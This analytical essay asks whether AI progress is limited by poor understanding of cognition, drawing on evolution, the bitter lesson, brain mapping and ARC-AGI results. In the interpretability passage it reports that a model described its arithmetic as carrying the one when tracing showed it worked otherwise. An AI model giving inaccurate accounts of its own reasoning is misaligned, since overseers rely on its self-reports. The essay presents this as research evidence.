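Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that his critics had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the book he had since written to answer such objections. He then made several arguments of uneven quality.

Allen and Greaves pointed out that the "law" of accelerating returns is not a physical law and may stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which make the behaviour of a gas predictable even though each particle moves at random. The comparison is weak because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from that of its particles, but nobody can derive a steady rate of invention from the behaviour of inventors.

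Kurzweil also argued from the size of the genome that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes, as Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports from an earlier round of the dispute. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. If every circuit had its own design, as he took Allen to mean, the design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. He estimated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about a billion pattern-recognising units.

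The calculation limits how long the recipe can be, but a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody has worked out perfect play. The biologist Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, rejected this line of argument and complained that Kurzweil's only basis for naming a date was a vague appeal to exponential growth. *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* reports that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on any single computation that the cortex repeats, and that there is little evidence that a uniform system could handle language. Artificial networks have since weakened the point about language, because a language model consists largely of one type of layer stacked dozens of times, though this is not evidence that the cortex works the same way.

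Kurzweil's best answer, made almost in passing, was that much of AI "has progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions", though he hoped that brain research would speed AI up. If so, the complexity brake slows neuroscience but need not slow AI.

### Evolution as a builder without understanding

Natural selection has no understanding of anything, and it produced human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into an argument, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, set out as follows:

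1. Evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Someone can reject the first premise by holding that part of the mind is not physical or that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Engineers don't have the hundreds of millions of years or the entire planet that evolution had.

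Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to rerun evolution on computers. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, and including all other animals multiplies the total by ten, then 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time. A very simple simulation of one neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating all of them in real time needs 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing raises that to 10³⁷ FLOP/s. Other levels of detail gave them a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. NVIDIA's planned 100-megawatt site, at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, is about 7 × 10¹⁵ times too slow for the very simple simulation.

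A deliberate search for intelligence could avoid much of evolution's waste. Most selection had nothing to do with intelligence, and much of it went into contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought such a search might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude of computing, but they couldn't say which. Neural network training gives some idea of how large the savings can be. A mutation changes a few genes, and the animal's survival is a noisy measure of their combined effect. The standard training method calculates which way to change each of a model's billions of parameters to reduce the error, and it needs only about three times as much computing as running the model.

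Shulman and Bostrom also found a subtler problem with the evidence, which is that people would observe the same history whether intelligence is easy to evolve or nearly impossible. Even if it appeared on only one inhabited planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the intelligent inhabitants of that planet would look back and find that evolution had produced them. How much this matters depends on unsettled rules for reasoning from one's own existence. One such rule favours theories on which more observers exist, so it supports easy evolution almost regardless of the evidence. Under the alternatives, they concluded, the evolutionary record is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. But the record rules out many of the ways that could be true, so the evolutionary argument should still raise confidence in human-level AI somewhat.

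In *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. According to the symposium's *Introduction*, one critic, the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky, holds that no computer can simulate microscopic physical processes with arbitrary precision. This objection is stronger against copying a brain than against the evolutionary argument, which doesn't require the machine to work like a brain.

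The luck objection concerns only how long a blind search would take. Even if the odds of success were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the process that produced intelligence had no theory of cognition, so such a theory can't be a precondition for intelligence.

### Aircraft and birds

People who doubt that AI needs a theory of the brain often point to aircraft. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imagined argument about flying machines, set before anyone had built one. One character predicts that they will arrive once engines deliver as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles. The other replies that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds and that an engine is no substitute for understanding how birds fly. The essay's historical data on engines support the first character. On this analogy, computing power corresponds to engine power, and the unexplained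 details of the brain matter less than they seem to.

The history of flight gives some support to both sides. The Wright brothers did not fully understand birds, and Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory for calculating the lift of a real wing only in 1918, fifteen years after their first flight. But they had measured the lift of some 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and they got the idea of steering by twisting the wings partly from watching birds. They understood a good deal about flying but rather little about birds, so the equivalent in AI would be to build the machine with some knowledge of learning and rather little of people.

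One success can't establish a rule, either. Physicists have understood how the Sun releases energy since the late 1930s, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station. A flying machine is also easy to test, because everyone can see whether it leaves the ground, while many mental abilities have no test as clear.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that human understanding has mostly held AI back. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he sees across seventy years of research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Later the gains level off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. The two methods he thinks can use almost unlimited computation are search, which tries out possibilities, and learning.

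His explanation is that a research project lasts a few years, during which computing power seems roughly fixed, so adding knowledge looks like the best way to improve performance. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and researchers whose methods can use it outperform the others.

Chess fits the pattern less neatly than Sutton suggests. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second. But it evaluated them using thousands of features that its designers had chosen and tuned with help from grandmasters. A clearer example of the pattern came twenty years later, when DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs.

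The best example is Go, where AlphaGo began by learning from about 30 million positions in human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat that version by 100 games to nil, which suggests that human knowledge had become unnecessary and was possibly a handicap.

According to Sutton, a speech recognition competition in the 1970s set programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract against statistical programs that did more calculation. The statistical programs won, and neural networks, which have even less built-in knowledge, later replaced them. But most recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, still represent sound on the mel scale, which psychologists derived in the 1930s from experiments on how people hear pitch.

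The strongest support for Sutton's argument since he wrote it has come from language. For decades, translation programs relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar. No one wrote grammar rules into today's language models. They learned to write by predicting text, without anyone first having to complete a theory of language. But people wrote that text, so the models did draw on the products of human cognition.

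Ideas from neuroscience and psychology did contribute elsewhere:

- The artificial neuron began in 1943 as a simplified model of a real one.
- Convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter across a whole image, goes back to experiments on the visual cortex of cats.
- Reinforcement learning owes much to psychologists' studies of how animals learn from reward. Sutton's own work drew on them.

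These borrowings concern how a system learns or takes in information, not the content of thought, such as what an expert knows about chess or grammar. Sutton's lesson applies to the content, and he accepts that modern vision systems use convolution. The roboticist Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, thought Sutton had conceded too much. Convolution works because people noticed that a cat is still a cat when it moves across the picture, and they built that knowledge in. Brooks also wanted to count everything a method requires, including the people who design the network and prepare its data. He has a point, but the knowledge in question amounts to a few facts about images, which is far less than a theory of vision.

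Wider surveys of the evidence mostly support Sutton's view. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found that the field had largely followed his principles. It also cites a comparison in which general techniques for stabilising a network's training worked better than techniques designed for reinforcement learning. The vision study is the weaker evidence, because it shows what researchers chose to do, and they could have been following a fashion.

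In a Fast Company Middle East essay, one writer predicts that methods based on the brain will replace deep learning, because the brain is the only thing that everyone agrees is intelligent. The writer admits that few people share this view.

The lesson has two limits. First, the economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for it to apply. Sutton's cases all come with either a perfect simulator, as in board games, or a huge supply of recordings and images, so they provide little evidence about fields that have neither. Second, Sutton names the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for the pattern. If computing grew much more slowly after 2028, built-in knowledge would keep its advantage for longer, and a better understanding of cognition would be more valuable. Limits on computing and on the understanding of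 cognition would then reinforce each other, but this supports only the case for a slowdown.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

The premise sounds plausible partly because "understanding" can mean a theory of human cognition, a theory of learning, or knowledge of what happens inside a particular trained model.

Developers built current AI systems even though human memory, reasoning and language remain poorly understood, and they made little use of any theory of human cognition.

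Developers have part of a theory of learning. They can calculate how to adjust each parameter, and scaling laws predict a model's error fairly well, but not which abilities will appear as models are scaled up. There is also no settled explanation of why very large networks learn general patterns when they have enough parameters to memorise much of their training data. Like the Wright brothers, developers have good measurements and an incomplete theory.

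Developers know very little about the inner workings of the models they train. A language model's abilities depend on billions of parameters that no person chose. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When a researcher asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as schools teach. Anthropic had built the model but still had to discover by experiment how it added. The tracing technique gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic tried.

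Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) opens with physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The argument that AI progress will peak depends on the converse, that people cannot create what they do not understand. Language models are a counterexample, because people created them but don't understand them.

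These systems don't yet match human cognition as a whole, and some abilities may turn out to need a theory of cognition. But a defender of the premise has to say which ones and why, because the general rule has already failed for translation, programming and much of mathematics. Those abilities would also have to be ones that no available training signal can produce, since training signals let developers do without a theory in those fields.

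Not understanding how AI systems work internally is the more practical obstacle. Developers who can't inspect a skill directly have to infer it from tests, which miss things. If OpenAI had better understood the inner workings of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it reportedly shelved, it might have been able to fix the model or show that it was harmless. So a lack of understanding can delay AI without limiting how capable it can become, and the delays may grow as systems take on riskier work.

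### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is another route, and it would require almost no theory of cognition. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate its parts, and the simulation would behave like the original even if no one could explain why.

Allen and Greaves rejected the idea of emulating a brain without understanding it. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, they wrote, is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people need a theory to decide which details they can safely leave out. If they can keep all the details, he argued, they don't need a theory, just as a music player can reproduce a song without understanding music. Kurzweil denied ever having proposed emulation without understanding, as Overcoming Bias'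 *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* notes, and wanted brain scans mainly as a source of ideas.

Hanson's analogy works only if the recording contains everything that matters. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows what a recording might miss. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its 302 neurons in 1986, but by 2025 nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out how strong most connections are and how chemicals drifting between cells change the cells' behaviour. Hanson can reply that this calls for better measurements rather than better theories. But those measurements don't exist yet, and choosing what to measure takes some theory.

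Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a map of the fly's brain into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube also became active, and most of the predictions they checked in live flies were right. They needed little theory of how flies think, but the model covers only a few behaviours and doesn't learn.

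Mapping has advanced quickly, as these approximate figures show:

| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, nervous system | 1986 | 302 | 7,000 |
| Human cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | May 2024 | 16,000 | 150 million |
| Fruit fly, female brain | October 2024 | 139,000 | 50 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | April 2025 | 84,000 | 523 million |

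In October 2025 another team released a map of about 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The mouse project, which the institute Allen founded helped lead, also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the animal watched videos. These recordings begin to supply the information on function that the worm's map lacked.

A map of a whole mammal brain is still a long way off. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain about 86 billion. The images of the human sample took up 1,400 terabytes, so images of a whole human brain, at roughly 1.3 million cubic millimetres, would take up nearly two billion terabytes.

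The American research programme that produced the mouse map had a budget of about $100 million, or roughly $1,200 for each neuron in the map. At that price, mapping a complete mouse brain would cost over $80 billion and a human one about $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. These figures are too high as forecasts, because the budget also paid for other teams and for inventing the methods.

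Labour may be a better guide to the difficulty of mapping a brain. People spent around 33 working years correcting the software's errors in the female fly's map, or about half an hour per neuron. At that rate, a mouse brain would take more than 16,000 working years and a human brain about 20 million. Mammalian neurons are longer and more tangled than a fly's, so each would probably take longer. Emulating a person therefore depends on software that makes far fewer mistakes, which will most likely come from better AI. AI could well match people by other means before anyone can copy a brain.

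A perfect copy would also be only as intelligent as the person it came from. Faster hardware could let it think more quickly, and many copies could work at once, but making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent. Improving on the original would require some knowledge of how it works, or a great deal of trial and error.

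## What can people still do that AI cannot?

People still learn from far less data than AI systems do, keep learning for decades, and cope easily with the physical world. They are also more dependable over long projects and in decisions that nobody can check. If AI were capped by how little we understand cognition, at least one of these abilities should stay out of reach however much models improved. By late 2026, none had clearly stayed out of reach. AI systems had gone from solving almost no unfamiliar puzzles to solving nearly all of them, although extra training on similar puzzles may explain part of the gain. They have improved least at learning after their training ends.

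### Learning from few examples

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. The largest training datasets of 2024 were more than 100,000 times as large. But a trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, set out to measure this ability to learn new tasks from a few examples.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program plays superbly and can learn nothing else. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Chollet defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can,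 as efficiently as a person.)

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a simple puzzle with three-by-three grids. Each row of the first grid has one grey square, and its position determines the colour of the whole row in the answer.

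The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Models could already recall more facts than any person, so a test of knowledge would have hidden the abilities they lacked. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and it comes with too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that now runs the tests, describes the design aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

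The design worked for about five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved around 20% of the puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models barely helped until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The foundation then released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on it in May 2025. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and OpenAI itself reported 95% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

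### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach the goal through at least six levels.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level, because the foundation left out games that fewer than two people finished. Many games had six or more solvers, but the average person would not solve them all.

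The score also depends on efficiency. On each level, it is

(actions a person needs / actions the AI needs)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

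At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Chollet had said in the spring, before the July and September results, that rapid gains on this test would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

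### What the second score shows

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games in a different setup. A model plays through a program called a harness, which shows it each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses old material when the record gets too long.

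Developers can also set how much a model reasons before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed to reason before each move when it had good memory. Without it, more reasoning helped a lot, probably because the model had to keep reconstructing its plans. Memory may also explain the odd result in the Standard column, where no reasoning beats low reasoning. A model that can't reason in private has to think in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

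OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when its reasoning was preserved and old material was condensed. With those two changes, it also wrote only a sixth as much. In the official harness, it had been working out each game from scratch after every move.

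So most of the gap comes from forgetting, and the lower score understates how well Astra discovers rules. But it also exposes a weakness, because the model could have written down anything it needed and often failed to record the right things. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under those conditions, and it uses 62.7% to compare models from different companies.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The headline goes too far, because the adapter supplied memory but no knowledge of the games. Other harnesses do supply it. With one that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but still scored 0% on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5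 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise accepts general settings that every customer can use and rejects anything made for the test.

### Did the models learn the skill or the test?

A developer can prepare a model for this kind of test without ever seeing the private puzzles, by training it on many similar synthetic ones. With enough of them, the private puzzles will closely resemble some that the model has already seen. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers and, in its reasoning, translated them into the colours that ARC uses, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

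The foundation deliberately made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to train a model for them. Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on ARC-like games. Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated failure, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall.

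Beger and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They took puzzles that models usually solve and asked for five other uses of the same rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that does
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid

Five leading models solved 63–89% of the original puzzles but managed all five extra tasks on only 21–58%. On 50 newly made puzzles, the figure fell to 1–8%. Some of the drop is expected because succeeding at five tasks in a row is harder than succeeding at one. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, all of them came out before Opus 5 and Astra, and there are no human scores for comparison. But these caveats don't easily explain why, even when a model had written a correct program for the rule, most of its mistakes on the other tasks contradicted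 that program. A person who can state a rule correctly would rarely contradict it in this way.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found a similar mixture with smaller, publicly available models. They wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on as many as 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the models had evidently grasped some rules properly. Puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, also had similar representations inside the models, even when the puzzles looked quite different.

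Most likely, models acquired a real ability to infer rules, targeted practice made that ability look broader than it is, and it remains less consistent than a person's. Astra's efficiency is hard to attribute to blind search, because with the adapter it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of its 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

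ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. Whether the gains came from general ability or from practice hardly matters for the peak argument, because AI acquired a supposedly human skill within six months once developers had a good test of it.

### Learning after training

A new employee makes far fewer mistakes after six months than in the first week. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before release, so the model can use what happens during a conversation but doesn't get better at the job. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. The Standard harness puts a model in much the same position after every move. The adapter solves this problem within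 a single game but doesn't change the model itself.

Continual learning is hard because new training tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two. It quickly lost the sums it had learned first. Researchers still test for this "catastrophic forgetting" by training a model on a series of tasks and then retesting it on the early ones. Mixing old examples into the new training helps but requires more compute.

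*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. Afterwards it answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly from memory, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied more.

For now, developers work around the problem by giving models long records of earlier work, letting them keep notes in files, and training a new version every few months. Notes work well for facts but less well for the kind of skill that Dreyfus thought nobody could write down. This gap probably limits how useful AI is in many jobs. It is weaker evidence for a cap on ability, since each new model does learn from what happened before its release, though in one batch every few months.

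### Reliability over long work

Gary Marcus, who announced in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, has long objected mainly that neural networks are unreliable. He argues that they learn which things usually occur together but don't build explicit models of how things work. In his view, this is why they do well on familiar cases but fail unpredictably on unusual ones, and why more data makes the failures rarer without removing the cause. He often compares them to driverless cars, which did impressively in demonstrations many years before anyone could trust them on ordinary roads.

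Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has a mathematical version of this worry. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step, the chance that it is still right after n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If errors are independent and permanent, a model with a 1% error rate per step gets through 100 steps without an error 37% of the time and through 500 steps less than 1% of the time. But reasoning models often repair their errors, for example by rewriting a program after it fails a test. METR's time horizons grew from minutes to at least 16 hours between 2023 and 2026, which could not have happened if mistakes always accumulated. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer work in early 2026.

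METR's usual time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate. In 2025 Ord suggested converting it to stricter standards by assuming that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. A 16-hour horizon at 50% success then becomes about 5 hours at 80%, 14 minutes at 99%, and less than a minute and a half at 99.9%. The real drop may be steeper, since METR's original estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80%.

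If Ord's assumption is roughly right, the need for reliability will delay AI progress but not stop it. The length of tasks that AI can complete with 99% reliability would grow from 14 minutes to 16 hours in about six doublings, or two years at one doubling every four months. Marcus would answer that the last failures are different in kind from earlier ones, and no benchmark yet has enough tasks, or long enough ones, to prove him wrong.

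He made his doubts testable in December 2024 by betting Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, drafting legal briefs without invented cases, and mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after its training data ended. This does not settle even the video game task, because the game is a sequel to a well-documented one.

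### The physical world

LeCun's larger objection is that language is the wrong thing to learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. Yet the child understands that unsupported objects fall and that things still exist when they are out of sight, facts that few people write down. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other physical data to predict how the objects and movements that matter will change, rather than predicting every pixel. Landymore calls these "world" models in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*.

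In a 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example that no text explains that if you push a table, the things on it move too. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about it correctly. Models can evidently learn more physics from text than he thought, at least for answering questions asked in words.

Models do worse on tasks that depend on vision. Researchers test intuitive physics by showing a model pairs of videos, one of which contains something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. On tests of this kind that Meta published in 2025, people got 85–95% right, while most models did little better than guessing on the hardest set. Bengio and colleagues also list counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space as weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 is not a useful test of these visual weaknesses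 because its designers deliberately left out fast reactions and difficult perception.

Machines can learn a physical skill such as driving, but they need much more experience than a person does. A teenager can learn to drive with a few dozen hours of practice. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 100 million miles by mid-2025, and the company had simulated far more. The taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but only in places their developers have prepared for.

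LeCun still held in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He expects other methods to reach it, so he is predicting that one approach will fall short, not that AI progress will stall.

### Judgement where no answer can be checked

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate any field they know well, provided they get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. No such feedback exists on whether a research question is worth asking.

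Researchers can still test this kind of judgement by asking experts. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals from 44 occupations compared a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model in September 2025 matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons, and OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December. Models can evidently improve at work that has no answer key. But each task came with clear instructions and all the necessary files, and in many jobs the harder part is deciding what the task should be.

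AI research is a good test of what people can still do that AI cannot. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

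Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. NeurIPS also rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so two typical human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The study is better evidence about which parts of research agents still do poorly. A few years earlier, agents could not have written the software for such a project. By mid-2026 they could, and the remaining weakness was their research judgement.

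This gap may last the longest, because reinforcement learning depends so heavily on automatic checks. It may also be the hardest to recognise as closed, because experts who disagree about whether research is good will also disagree about whether an AI has learned to do good research.

### What AI researchers expected

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The 475 respondents were mostly academics, who may know less than company researchers about unreleased models but have less reason to promote them.

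Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 have since risen faster than most of these researchers would probably have guessed. Whether this counts against them depends on what they meant by "current approaches". If they meant training ever larger models on ever more text, they can reply that the gains came largely from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better memory. The gains are harder to reconcile with the view that neural networks as such had reached their limits.

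The survey asked about a method, and respondents who doubted it may still expect progress to continue. In a *Guardian* interview that Landymore quotes, Bengio said there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", but he considered it unlikely.

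## Is there a limit to intelligence itself?

Intelligence almost certainly has limits, because no method solves every problem and no amount of thought can replace some experiments. But these limits apply to people as well as machines, and there is little evidence that they lie near the human level. The best human players are almost perfect at a few simple games, but machines are far ahead of them in chess and Go. Several authors claim to have proved that machines must remain less intelligent than people, but each proof depends on a doubtful or false assumption.

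### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known of these proofs in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The proof starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, so exact that a computer can check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

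For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

Lucas argued as follows:

1. Suppose a machine has all of a person's mathematical ability. A machine follows rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
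2. If F is consistent, the machine can't prove G.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine doesn't have all of the person's ability after all.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a Gödel statement of its own.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, concerns the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so a person whose reasoning amounted to F couldn't prove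 it either.

We also do not know that people reason consistently. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few principles that seemed self-evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. Lucas answered this objection by saying that people correct their mistakes when they notice them. Penrose limited the argument to what mathematicians accept after careful reflection, but Frege had reflected very carefully on his principles.

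Mathematicians trust that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but they can prove it only by assuming something stronger, such as set theory. A program that works in set theory can give the same proof and then prove arithmetic's Gödel statement.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. A widely accepted conjecture is that a computer can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, mentions Penrose's proposal as an exception. Even if he were right, the process would limit only today's kind of computer, because engineers who understood it could presumably build it into a machine.

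### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A newer proof comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can make a human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour, because the training would take far too long.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes more than 10³⁰, or about 40 trillion years on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

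The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than real engineers do:

- The data contain no errors. Each example pairs a situation with something that people might do in it.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet.
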